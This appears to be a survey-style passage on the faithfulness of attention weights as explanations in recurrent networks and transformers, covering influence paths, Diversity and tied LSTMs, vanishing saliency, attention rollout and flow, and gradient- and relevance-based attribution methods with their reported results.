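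Bibal and colleagues replied in their survey that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if attention could also explain their decisions. They added that the dispute had led researchers to develop more faithful forms of attention. The first point is weak because computing a gradient takes so little compute. The second is a reason to change how models use attention, but it doesn't justify trusting the attention weights of existing models.

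A plausible explanation only has to be believable. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that people often explain their own past actions with a believable story that may not describe what happened in their brains. If a model's explanation is held to the same standard, several explanations can be acceptable, and they should be evaluated by asking people. Jain and Wallace hadn't done so, and Wiegreffe and Pinter saw nothing in either paper that invalidated earlier work on plausible explanations.

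Human studies do support attention in this respect. Bibal and colleagues describe one in which judges closely agreed on whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 examples were relevant. In another, the words that people highlighted as important matched the attention weights of recurrent networks fairly well. Some researchers train attention to match human highlighting. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which people completed a task faster with attention trained this way than with ordinary attention. Bibal and colleagues consider such training promising where explanations need to be plausible as well as faithful.

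Jacovi and Goldberg used an imaginary system to show why such benefits are no evidence of faithfulness. Its heat map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking maps, yet the maps would reveal nothing about how the model reached those answers. Researchers have shown that real models can also be trained to display attention maps that mislead people about what the models rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg were most concerned about uses such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where a judge might mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

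## Measuring and closing the recurrent routes, 2019 to 2020

The 2019 tests compared models with different encoders, so they gave only indirect evidence of how much influence travels through the recurrent state and the memory cell. Other researchers either measured the influence along each route inside recurrent networks or changed the encoder so that less information could pass from one position to another.

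### Influence by route in a language model

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, split integrated gradients by route. A gradient is a sum over routes, so its average along the path from baseline to input is one too. Each route gets its own score:

score of a route = (x − x') × average over the path of the product of the derivatives along that route

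A word's scores across all the routes add up to its ordinary integrated gradients score. Later work applied the same decomposition to BERT, a transformer.

Lu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. For example, "the boys behind the tree" must be followed by "run", not "runs". They defined the output as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Their baseline changed only the subject, replacing its word vector with the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys". The attribution therefore measured the effect of the noun's grammatical number, leaving out the rest of its meaning.

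The same route had the largest positive score in every type of sentence. The subject's number entered the first layer's memory cell as candidate content, then passed through that layer's recurrent state into the second layer's memory cell. It stayed there while the model processed the words between the subject and the verb, then left through the recurrent state in time to affect the verb. The table shows this route's share of the total positive influence.

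| Between subject and verb | Number of routes | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

If the positive influence were divided equally among the 41,561 routes, each would carry about 0.002%, so even 3% is a high concentration. But the other routes still carry 97%, and Lu and colleagues go too far in calling those routes' contribution insignificant. Within the main route, two of the 650 units in the second layer's memory cell consistently carried the most influence. An earlier study of the same model had identified the same two by switching units off and measuring the drop in accuracy.

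They also tested the main route by freezing parts of the network at their average values, so that those parts no longer varied with the sentence. They then counted how often the model still ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Parts left working | Prepositional phrase | Prepositional phrase and adverb |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 87% | 96% |
| Only the main route from the subject | 70% | 69% |
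| All except the main route from the subject | 51% | 55% |
| All except the main route from the noun in between | 93% | 99% |

Without the main route, the model did little better than guessing. With only that route, it kept less than half of its advantage over guessing in the longer sentences, so the route is necessary but not sufficient. The test is also less precise than its name suggests, because freezing the candidate content at the subject blocks every route that begins there, including many that later leave the memory cell.

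The last row of the table covers nouns such as "tree", which stand between the subject and the verb. Information about their grammatical number travels along the same main route, and when their number differs from the subject's, it makes the model more likely to choose the wrong verb form. Blocking this information made the model more accurate.

This language model has no attention layer, so Lu and colleagues had no attention weights to compare with their scores. But the model predicts the verb from the recurrent state at the word just before it, as it would if an attention layer gave that word a weight of 1. For "the boys behind the tree", a map of those weights would highlight only "tree", although "boys" determines the correct verb and "tree" favors the wrong one. The sentences are short, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the main route's share would keep shrinking in longer ones.

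### Recurrence in the weights only

The most drastic way to close the recurrent routes is to remove recurrence from the vectors that attention weighs. Choi and colleagues had already done this in 2016 with RETAIN, a heart failure prediction model whose two recurrent networks compute only the attention weights. RETAIN gives each medical code its own term in the prediction, but that term leaves out any effect the code has on the weights of other codes.

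In one of Choi and colleagues' own examples, RETAIN gave a patient with several heart conditions a risk of 24.7%. When they added two kinds of heart medication to the record, the risk fell to 21.7%. The medications had negative terms of their own, but adding them also reduced the positive terms for heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The formula attributes only the first effect to the medications. It includes the second in the terms for the two diseases, as if they had become less dangerous by themselves.

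Reversing the order of the same patient's visits had a larger effect, lowering the predicted risk to 9.0%. The codes were the same, so the change came entirely from the weights. RETAIN's terms show which codes lost influence, but a reader has to compare the two records to see that the order of the visits was responsible.

RETAIN predicted as well as an ordinary recurrent network and at least as well as standard attention on top of a recurrent encoder. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.871, compared with 0.862 for standard attention, a difference of only about one standard deviation. Logistic regression on counts of the codes reached 0.790. RETAIN took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for the ordinary network, at nearly the same speed per pass.

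### Encoder vectors that differ more

Mohankumar and colleagues kept the recurrent encoder but tried to stop its vectors from all resembling one another. Their first design, the Orthogonal LSTM, changes each new recurrent state before passing it on. If ĥ_t is the state that an ordinary LSTM would compute and m_t is the sum of the earlier states, the new state is

h_t = ĥ_t − ((ĥ_t · m_t) / (m_t · m_t)) m_t

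This removes the part of the state that points in the same direction as the earlier ones. For example, if ĥ_t is (3, 1) and m_t is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1).

Their second design, the Diversity LSTM, leaves the equations unchanged but adds a training penalty that grows with the average alignment between the vectors and their mean. On IMDB film reviews, this alignment fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

They then compared the attention weights with integrated gradients, using Pearson correlation. The table includes the accuracy of a non-mixing model.

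| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, non-mixing | Correlation, ordinary LSTM | Correlation, Diversity LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of questions with the same meaning | 78.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% | −0.06 | 0.21 |
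| Simplest bAbI questions | 99.1% | 100.0% | 42.0% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1% | 58.2% | 37.4% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The bAbI result is the most impressive. Jain and Wallace had found close agreement between attention and gradients on such questions only in models that couldn't answer them well. The Diversity LSTM answered all of them correctly, which requires using context, and its attention weights still agreed closely with integrated gradients. The gain is less useful on IMDB because the non-mixing model was nearly as accurate and is simpler to explain.

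Accuracy fell by about a percentage point or less on most of these datasets, but by almost five points on the CNN questions. The Orthogonal LSTM's results were more mixed. Its accuracy dropped to 54.3% on the CNN questions and to 87.1% on the diabetes dataset, but it raised accuracy from 40.1% to 56.1% on the bAbI questions that require two facts.

Entailment was the exception, where the penalty made the vectors less alike, lowering their average alignment from 0.56 to 0.12, but attention agreed less with integrated gradients than before. Vectors can differ from one another without each representing its own word. For example, an encoder that moved every word's content one place to the right would produce vectors as varied as the words themselves, but its attention map would always highlight the wrong word.

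People found the new maps more plausible, even on entailment, where the maps agreed less with integrated gradients than the old ones did. Three annotators from a group of 15 computer science graduates compared the two maps for each of 200 examples per dataset. By majority vote, they chose the Diversity LSTM's map as the better explanation in 62% of the entailment examples, 72% of the Yelp reviews and 99% of the bAbI questions.

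The weight on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. This fits Mohankumar and colleagues' suspicion that the vectors at punctuation marks had held summaries of the surrounding text. They also trained a separate network to find a short set of words from which each classifier could still make accurate predictions. In film-review sentences, the ordinary LSTM gave such words 35% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave them 62%, even though its sets were shorter. This is better evidence than the annotators' votes, because it depends on how well the classifier can predict from those words.

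### Vectors tied to their own words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, aimed more directly at the link between a vector and its word. They argued that training a classifier rewards only the correct label, so nothing makes the encoder's vector at "waste" keep information about "waste". Their main remedy, which they call tying, adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

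Here e_t is the word vector, h_t is the encoder's vector at the same position, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder can still add context to h_t, but doing so moves h_t away from e_t and increases the penalty.

They shuffled the attention weights of trained classifiers instead of comparing attention with gradients. They reasoned that if a prediction stays the same after shuffling, it is compatible with too many different attention maps. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs, and the points lost through shuffling.

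| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Loss from shuffling | Tied LSTM | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Type of anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered the score by at most 1.2 points here and made the predictions depend much more on where the weight fell. Tutek and Šnajder also tried attaching the word vector to the encoder's vector, which had less effect. Shuffling then lowered the IMDB score by 14.0 points, hardly more than the original 13.4. Adding the two vectors gave similar results.

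Adding the word vector failed even though it preserved the word. On IMDB, it raised the estimated mutual information between words and encoder vectors from 2.5 to 5.0, close to the 5.2 reached with tying. Addition probably failed because it leaves traces of other words in each vector, which tying penalizes. Closing the recurrent routes therefore seems to require keeping other words out of a vector as well as preserving its own word.

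Tutek and Šnajder also showed how widely an ordinary LSTM spreads its decision across positions. They ran the classifier's last layer on each encoder vector alone, as if that position had all the attention. For the news articles, the average probability from a single position was 0.887, where 0.5 would be undecided. Most positions, including neutral words, could evidently have produced the prediction alone. Tying lowered the average to 0.615.

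Sensitivity to shuffling is still a weak test of an attention map, because an encoder that moves every word one place to the right would be just as sensitive. Some of the losses may also come from the classifier's threshold. In a tied anemia model with dot-product attention, equal weights reduced the F1 score from 91.0 to zero. The model no longer recognized any positive case, perhaps because every text had moved to the negative side of the threshold. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful map as one that puts most of its weight on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what others call plausible.

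Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, extended the work to many more recurrent designs. Tying increased attention on words that people consider important by an average of 53.6%.

Deeper encoders may need stronger measures. In a preliminary experiment on IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary LSTM's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tied LSTMs with the same numbers of layers lost 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. Each layer mixes information from different words further, so we would expect the attention weights at the top to matter less.

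### When gradients to early inputs fade

Judging attention by its agreement with gradients assumes that the gradients are sound. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) questioned this assumption for LSTMs that predict from their last state. A forget gate multiplies the gradient for an early input at every step along the memory cell. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 0.06% of the gradient remains after seventy steps.

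Ismail and colleagues concluded that gradients can't reliably find important inputs from arbitrary time steps. Their formula somewhat exaggerates the problem because it also multiplies by the output gate at every step, whereas content in the memory cell passes through that gate only when it leaves.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 time steps of random noise. They added 1 to certain features in one block of steps for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block indicated the class. They measured the overlap between the size of the gradients and the size of the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1.

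| Position of the block | Accuracy, LSTM | Overlap, LSTM | Accuracy, LSTM with attention on top | Overlap, LSTM with attention on top |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100.0% | 0.048 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100.0% | 0.048 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 100.0% | 0.045 |

The LSTM's gradients missed both the early and the middle blocks, but the resulting map was wrong only for the middle block. With the early block, the LSTM was barely better than guessing. It had not learned to use the block, so a map that leaves it blank is accurate. With the middle block, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and could only have got the answer from steps 30 to 70.

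The overlap score can mislead because gradients that are tiny everywhere score near zero even if the largest ones are in the right place. But the gradient maps that Ismail and colleagues published for the middle block also show importance only in the last few steps.

Brain scans gave a similar result. Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognize which task a person was doing in a scanner, using recordings that ended with a period of rest. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. But when Ismail and colleagues ranked the inputs by the LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%.

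For comparison, they built a modified LSTM whose cell receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at every step, which gives early inputs a short route to the output. Removing the inputs that this model's gradients ranked highest lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The ordinary LSTM had therefore been relying on inputs that its own gradients ranked too low, which is strong evidence of a fault in ranking inputs by gradients.

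In other cases fading is a true report, because recurrent networks do forget. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, built forgetting into their attribution method, REAT. It scores a word as

W [(h_t − a_t × h_(t−1)) × a_(t+1) × … × a_T]

where W is the last layer's weights for the chosen label and a_t is the share of the old state that the network keeps at word t. The part in round brackets is what the network added at the word, and the remaining factors are how much of it survived to the end. The formula is exact for one common relative of the LSTM, the GRU, and approximate for the LSTM itself.

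One test of REAT used 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleting the part with the higher score. In a GRU, this lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 0.311, compared with 0.213 for a version that ignored forgetting and 0.255 for integrated gradients. Forgetting evidently mattered in these texts, though the choice of "but" favors any method that gives more credit to later words, since the second part usually contains the verdict. REAT also repeats a mistake of attention maps by crediting a word with everything the network added at its position, even when earlier words determined what was added.

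Deleting or changing an early input can show whether the model forgot it or the attribution map is faulty. If the output changes although the input's attribution is near zero, the attribution is wrong. Ismail and colleagues tested only plain gradients, so their results don't show how integrated gradients would have done. Under completeness, the attributions from integrated gradients would have had to add up to the whole change in output, but the method could still have assigned them to the wrong steps. Not every signal fades, however. In the language model that Lu and colleagues studied, the memory cell kept the subject's grammatical number until the verb, and integrated gradients detected it there.

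Fading should also be less of a problem for the classifiers in the 2019 dispute than for LSTMs that predict from their last state, because an attention layer gives every position a short route to the output. In the artificial data, the LSTM with attention on top used the early block perfectly, and its gradients overlapped about equally well with the early, middle and late blocks.

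## Transformers: routes that attention weights leave out, 2020 to 2022

Transformers have no recurrent state or memory cell, so they lack the two routes that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan pointed to in 2017. They use attention in every layer, and any position can draw directly on any other. Attention weights still don't account for a word's full effect on the output, because transformers add other routes.

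### One transformer layer

A transformer layer receives one vector for each token and computes a new vector for each. Attention does part of this work, in several separate units, or heads. For each position i, a head multiplies the vector x_i by matrices that training has set, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value vector f(x_i). The score of position j for position i comes from the query of one and the key of the other:

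e_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query, usually 64. Softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights α_ij, and the head computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j α_ij f(x_j).

The layer adds together the results of all its heads and then adds the original vector x_i. This last addition is a skip connection, which copies a position's vector past the heads. Layer normalization then rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. After that comes a feed-forward block, which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately and has its own skip connection and normalization. In symbols:

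u_i = norm(x_i + Σ_heads Σ_j α_ij f(x_j))

new x_i = norm(u_i + feedforward(u_i))

Most studies in this period used BERT, a transformer encoder. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 128 tokens produces about 2.4 million attention weights. To classify a text, BERT puts a classification token at the start and computes the label from that token's final vector. A common attention map shows only the weights from the classification token to the other tokens in the last layer.

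### What replaces the recurrent routes

In the first layer, each vector holds a single word and its place in the text, so an attention weight there belongs to one word. From the second layer on, the vectors also contain content from other positions, so a weight on position 5 applies to everything in that position's vector. Printing that weight over word 5 attributes all of it to one word, the same mistake as in the two-word recurrent network, where most of h_2 came from word 1.

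Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed that this can become a problem by the second layer. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, which it got right 96% of the time. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the first layer, the classification token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. The correlation fell to 0.10 in the second layer and −0.11 in the third, and it was only 0.29 in the last layer, which is closest to the decision.

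Skip connections, which have no attention weights, can carry a word's vector up through many layers at its own position before a head carries it anywhere else. They also limit the effect of a large attention weight, because if the copied vector is much longer than the weighted sum added to it, even a weight of 1 changes the result only slightly.

As in the earlier classifiers, words also affect the attention weights. A word's key helps set the weight it receives from other positions, and its query helps set every weight at its own position.

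Feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions, but they can amplify, shrink or cancel what the attention heads have brought in. A gradient of the whole network includes these effects, as it does in an LSTM.

### Weights and value vectors

Even within one head, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a value vector of length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a value vector of length 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum, while the second adds one of length 0.2, more than twice as long.

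In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of the weighted value vectors in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the value vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. If that variation were random, the attention weights would still be a rough guide to what each token adds.

Researchers had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of each piece of text, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators with larger weights tended to have shorter value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. The weights were therefore most misleading for the tokens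 that stood out most in attention maps. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, it may put most of its weight on a token whose vector adds almost nothing.

Rarer words also tended to have longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words like "the" mainly through their value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

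Kobayashi and colleagues used both measures to align words in a German-to-English translation system. In the best layer, the error rate was 47.7% for attention weights and 41.4% for weighted lengths. These rates fell to 29.8% and 25.0% when the researchers matched each source word with the target word that the decoder had just taken in, instead of the one it was about to produce. Choosing the right target word thus helped more than including the lengths. For comparison, the standard alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4%. The choice of layer also mattered, since the average error rate over all layers was above 60% in every case.

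Vector length can also be misleading, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long vector has little effect if later layers don't respond to its direction.

### How much the skip connection carries

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended this measurement to the skip connection around the attention heads and the normalization that follows it. They split each position's new vector into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, then divided the length of the first part by the sum of both lengths. The table shows how the average ratio for BERT-base depends on what the estimate includes.

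| Basis of the estimate | Share from other positions |
|---|---:|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weighted value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, if the skip connection counts for half | 48.6% |
| Weighted value vectors and actual skip connection | 22.3% |
| The same with layer normalization | 18.8% |

By the most complete measure, more than 80% of the vector a layer builds for a position came from that position itself, although the attention weights alone suggest that almost all of it came from other positions. The share from other positions was lower in deeper models, at 15% in BERT-large compared with 37% in BERT-tiny.

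BERT can still make substantial use of context, because the small share that each layer takes from other positions adds up. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of a position's own content, and we treat vector lengths as shares, only about 8% of the final vector would come from content that stayed at that position throughout. The measurement also leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

### Tracing influence through BERT

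Vector lengths show how much arrives at a position, but not how much of it affects the output. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured this by splitting integrated gradients by route, as Lu had done for an LSTM. The baseline replaced each word's vector with that of BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word.

BERT has far too many routes to list. In a six-layer version, a sentence of just over ten words has at least a million routes from position to position, and at least 100 billion if each head and skip connection counts separately. Lu and colleagues therefore used a greedy search for each input word:

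1. Start with the word and the output, and consider all the routes between them.
2. In the first layer, find the position through which the most influence passes, and keep only the routes that go through it.
3. Do the same in each later layer, which leaves a single chain of positions.
4. For each step of the chain, choose the head or skip connection that carries the most influence.

They applied this to a six-layer BERT that had to choose the right form of a verb or pronoun, with 1,000 sentences for each of six types. They also applied it to BERT-base on 220 short film-review sentences. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the routes they found, about three for every attention head. In two of the examples, the grammatical number of "farmer" or "farmers" stayed at the noun's position through several layers of skip connections. A single head then carried it to the verb's position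 in the last layer.

The 75.4% counts nodes on selected routes, not the share of all influence that travels through skip connections, and the search favors influence that stays at the same position. Suppose staying at the same position carries an influence of 0.2, while moving to each of eight other positions carries 0.1. The search selects the route that stays, although 0.8 of the influence moves. Similarly, in the last step, the search compares one skip connection with 8 or 12 heads individually. The selected routes carried only 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the grammar tasks, and about 1% in the film reviews.

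Lu and colleagues then tested whether BERT could still do its tasks with only the chains of positions found by the search. They set the vectors at all other positions to zero in each layer. For comparison, they also tried keeping the same number of vectors from the chains with the largest attention weights, or from random chains. The table gives the accuracy.

| Task | Whole model | Chains from gradients | Chains from attention | Random chains |
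|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verb after "the author that the guard likes" | 96% | 96% | 61% | 55% |
| Verb after "the author that likes the guard" | 100% | 99% | 55% | 60% |
| Verb after "the mechanic said the author" | 100% | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| Verb after "the author next to the guard" | 100% | 96% | 63% | 55% |
| "Himself" or "themselves" | 83% | 98% | 56% | 55% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 73% | 99% | 65% | 56% |
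| Film-review sentences | 92% | 97% | 47% | 52% |

The average is 98% for chains from gradients and 57% for chains from attention, barely above the 55% for random chains. But the test gives gradients an advantage, because Lu and colleagues used the correct answer to define influence and kept only chains that favored it. This is probably also why the reduced model chose pronouns better than the whole one. Attention weights contain no information about which answer is correct. Another gradient method, which picked the most influential position in each layer separately, averaged 89%, so most of the gain over attention seems to come from using gradients and the correct answer, and less from following whole routes.

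A further test gives better evidence that skip connections matter. When Lu and colleagues kept only the individual heads and skip connections on the routes, average accuracy was 72%. When they replaced each of those skip connections with all the heads at the same step, accuracy fell to 52%, even though more of the model was active.

Attention weights were somewhat related to the routes. In the grammar tasks, the head that the search chose also had the largest weight between those two positions in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

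### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema tried to repair attention maps by following the weights through all the layers. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from a position in the layer below. It averages the weights over the heads and allows for the skip connection by giving it half of the total:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

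Here W is the table of averaged weights, and I gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the tables for successive layers multiplies the proportions along each route and adds the resulting products across routes.

Suppose a transformer has two layers and two words, and computes its answer at position 2. In layer 1, position 1 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two words, while position 2 gives them 0.9 and 0.1. In layer 2, position 2 gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two positions. With the skip connections, these become:

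- layer 1, position 1: 0.8 and 0.2
- layer 1, position 2: 0.45 and 0.55
- layer 2, position 2: 0.1 and 0.9

Each word can reach the answer through either position, so rollout gives

word 1: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.485

word 2: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.515

The result depends heavily on how much the skip connection counts.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights in layer 2 alone | 20% | 80% |
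| Rollout without skip connections | 84% | 16% |
| Rollout, half from skip connections | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Rollout, four fifths from skip connections | 21% | 79% |

The last row comes closest to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, so rollout's standard rule probably exaggerates how much BERT's layers mix the words. The last row nearly matches the first only by coincidence.

Attention flow, the other method, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between each word and the answer. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, word 1 scores 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and word 2 scores 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65. These scores are upper limits, so they needn't add up to 1.

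In the six-layer verb model, rollout and flow both clearly improved on the plain attention weights. For the last layer, the correlation with the effect of replacing words rose from 0.29 for the plain weights to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlation with gradients rose less, from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. But in DistilBERT, on 100 film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the plain weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The gains in the verb model may not carry over to larger models trained on general text.

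Attention rollout and attention flow both leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the effect of the input words on the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) added in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, and that it produces the same map for every possible answer. Flow's running time can grow with the fourth power of the text's length, and *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models for that reason.

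Later versions of rollout replaced the raw attention weights with better measurements of each layer. *GlobEnc* (2022) uses vector lengths that account for skip connections and both normalizations, but not for what the feed-forward block computes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses a different measure of what each token adds and reports much more faithful results than *GlobEnc*. *GlobEnc* describes the second normalization as important because it counteracts the first, while *Measuring the Mixing* finds its effect negligible.

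Researchers still use plain rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image transformer, with the same half-and-half rule. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it more cautiously, to describe the exchange between positions that attention makes possible rather than how the model's vectors change.

### Integrated gradients on attention weights

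Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scored the attention weights by their effect on the output. They applied integrated gradients to the weights instead of the word vectors, with zero attention as the baseline:

score of weight A_ij = A_ij × ∫ ∂F(αA)/∂A_ij dα

where A stands for the weights in a layer and α rises from 0 to 1. They used 20 steps. A large weight gets a small score if the output barely responds to it.

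In one example, BERT classified two sentences as contradictory. The separator had large weights but low scores, while links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest scores. Hao and colleagues also removed heads in order of their scores. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer severely reduced accuracy, while removing heads by average attention weight had a smaller effect. In an attack on the entailment model, they added a pattern of high-scoring words to the premise, which cut accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. Unlike a sensible-looking map, these tests show that the scores identify parts of the model and the input that matter.

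The scores still apply to pairs of positions within a layer, but in upper layers each position combines information from several words. The method also treats the weights as independent variables, so it leaves out the influence of the words that determined them. Skip connections carry information even when attention is zero, so information that travels only through them gets no score.

Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, object that zero attention is therefore not a neutral baseline. The scores still add up to a difference in output, but the output at zero attention may already favor one answer. Ouyang and colleagues also object that the other heads stay active, but they assume the method scales one head at a time. Hao and colleagues' formula scales all the heads in a layer together, so the objection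 applies only to heads in other layers. Ouyang and colleagues avoided both problems by building a small classifier with one head and no skip connection around it. That works for a new model designed to be explained this way, but not for an existing BERT.

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) interpreted the method as scaling the weights in all layers at once. They argued that this can distort the gradients, because the weights in upper layers depend on what happens in lower ones. They instead changed one layer at a time and let the model compute the other layers' weights as usual. This restores some of the effect of words on later attention weights. But the scores from different layers no longer add up to a single change in output, because each layer can get full credit for a result that depended on several layers.

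Ye and colleagues tested whether attributions could predict how a question-answering model would react to realistic changes in the text. For example, if the model correctly says that two films are both documentaries, its answer might or might not change when the text is edited to call one of them a romance. They predicted that the answer would change if the attribution score of the relevant words was above a threshold. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

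| Method | Comparisons | Two-step questions | Misleading sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Integrated gradients on word vectors | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Attention weights, all layers together | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| Attention weights, layer by layer | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

The correction helped most with comparisons, but there were only 50 of these, so the gap between 84% and 66% is nine examples. There were also only 50 two-step questions, and the gain was negligible on the 276 cases with misleading sentences. Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the same examples, so all the figures are somewhat too high. Scoring links between positions did not in itself help on comparisons, since the version that scaled all layers together did worse than integrated gradients on word vectors.

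### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output and can include every part of a transformer. An early version, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), stopped at the heads and didn't continue to the input words. Chefer and colleagues carried it through all the layers and combined it with gradients. For each attention weight, they computed its relevance R to a chosen answer and the gradient G of that answer's score. They then replaced rollout's table of weights with

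A = I + average over heads of max(0, G × R)

and multiplied the tables for all the layers, as in rollout. The resulting map can differ between answers. For a photograph of two animals, for instance, it can highlight one animal for each label.

If a skip connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the usual rule assigns them relevance of 1,000 and −999, and such numbers can grow extremely large over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevance values in proportion to their size, so each becomes about 0.5. The total stays at 1, but the rescaled values no longer show that the two parts almost cancelled.

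They tested the maps on an image transformer by masking pixels in the 50,000 photographs of a standard test set. With a good map, masking the most relevant pixels first should reduce accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should reduce it slowly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for each order. The last column shows how well the maps overlap with outlines people drew of the object in 4,276 photographs.

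| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention in the last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0% |

The improvement over rollout was larger in the overlap test than in the masking tests, where it was modest. Overlap mainly tests plausibility, since a classifier may rely on the background as well as the object. Masking tests faithfulness more directly.

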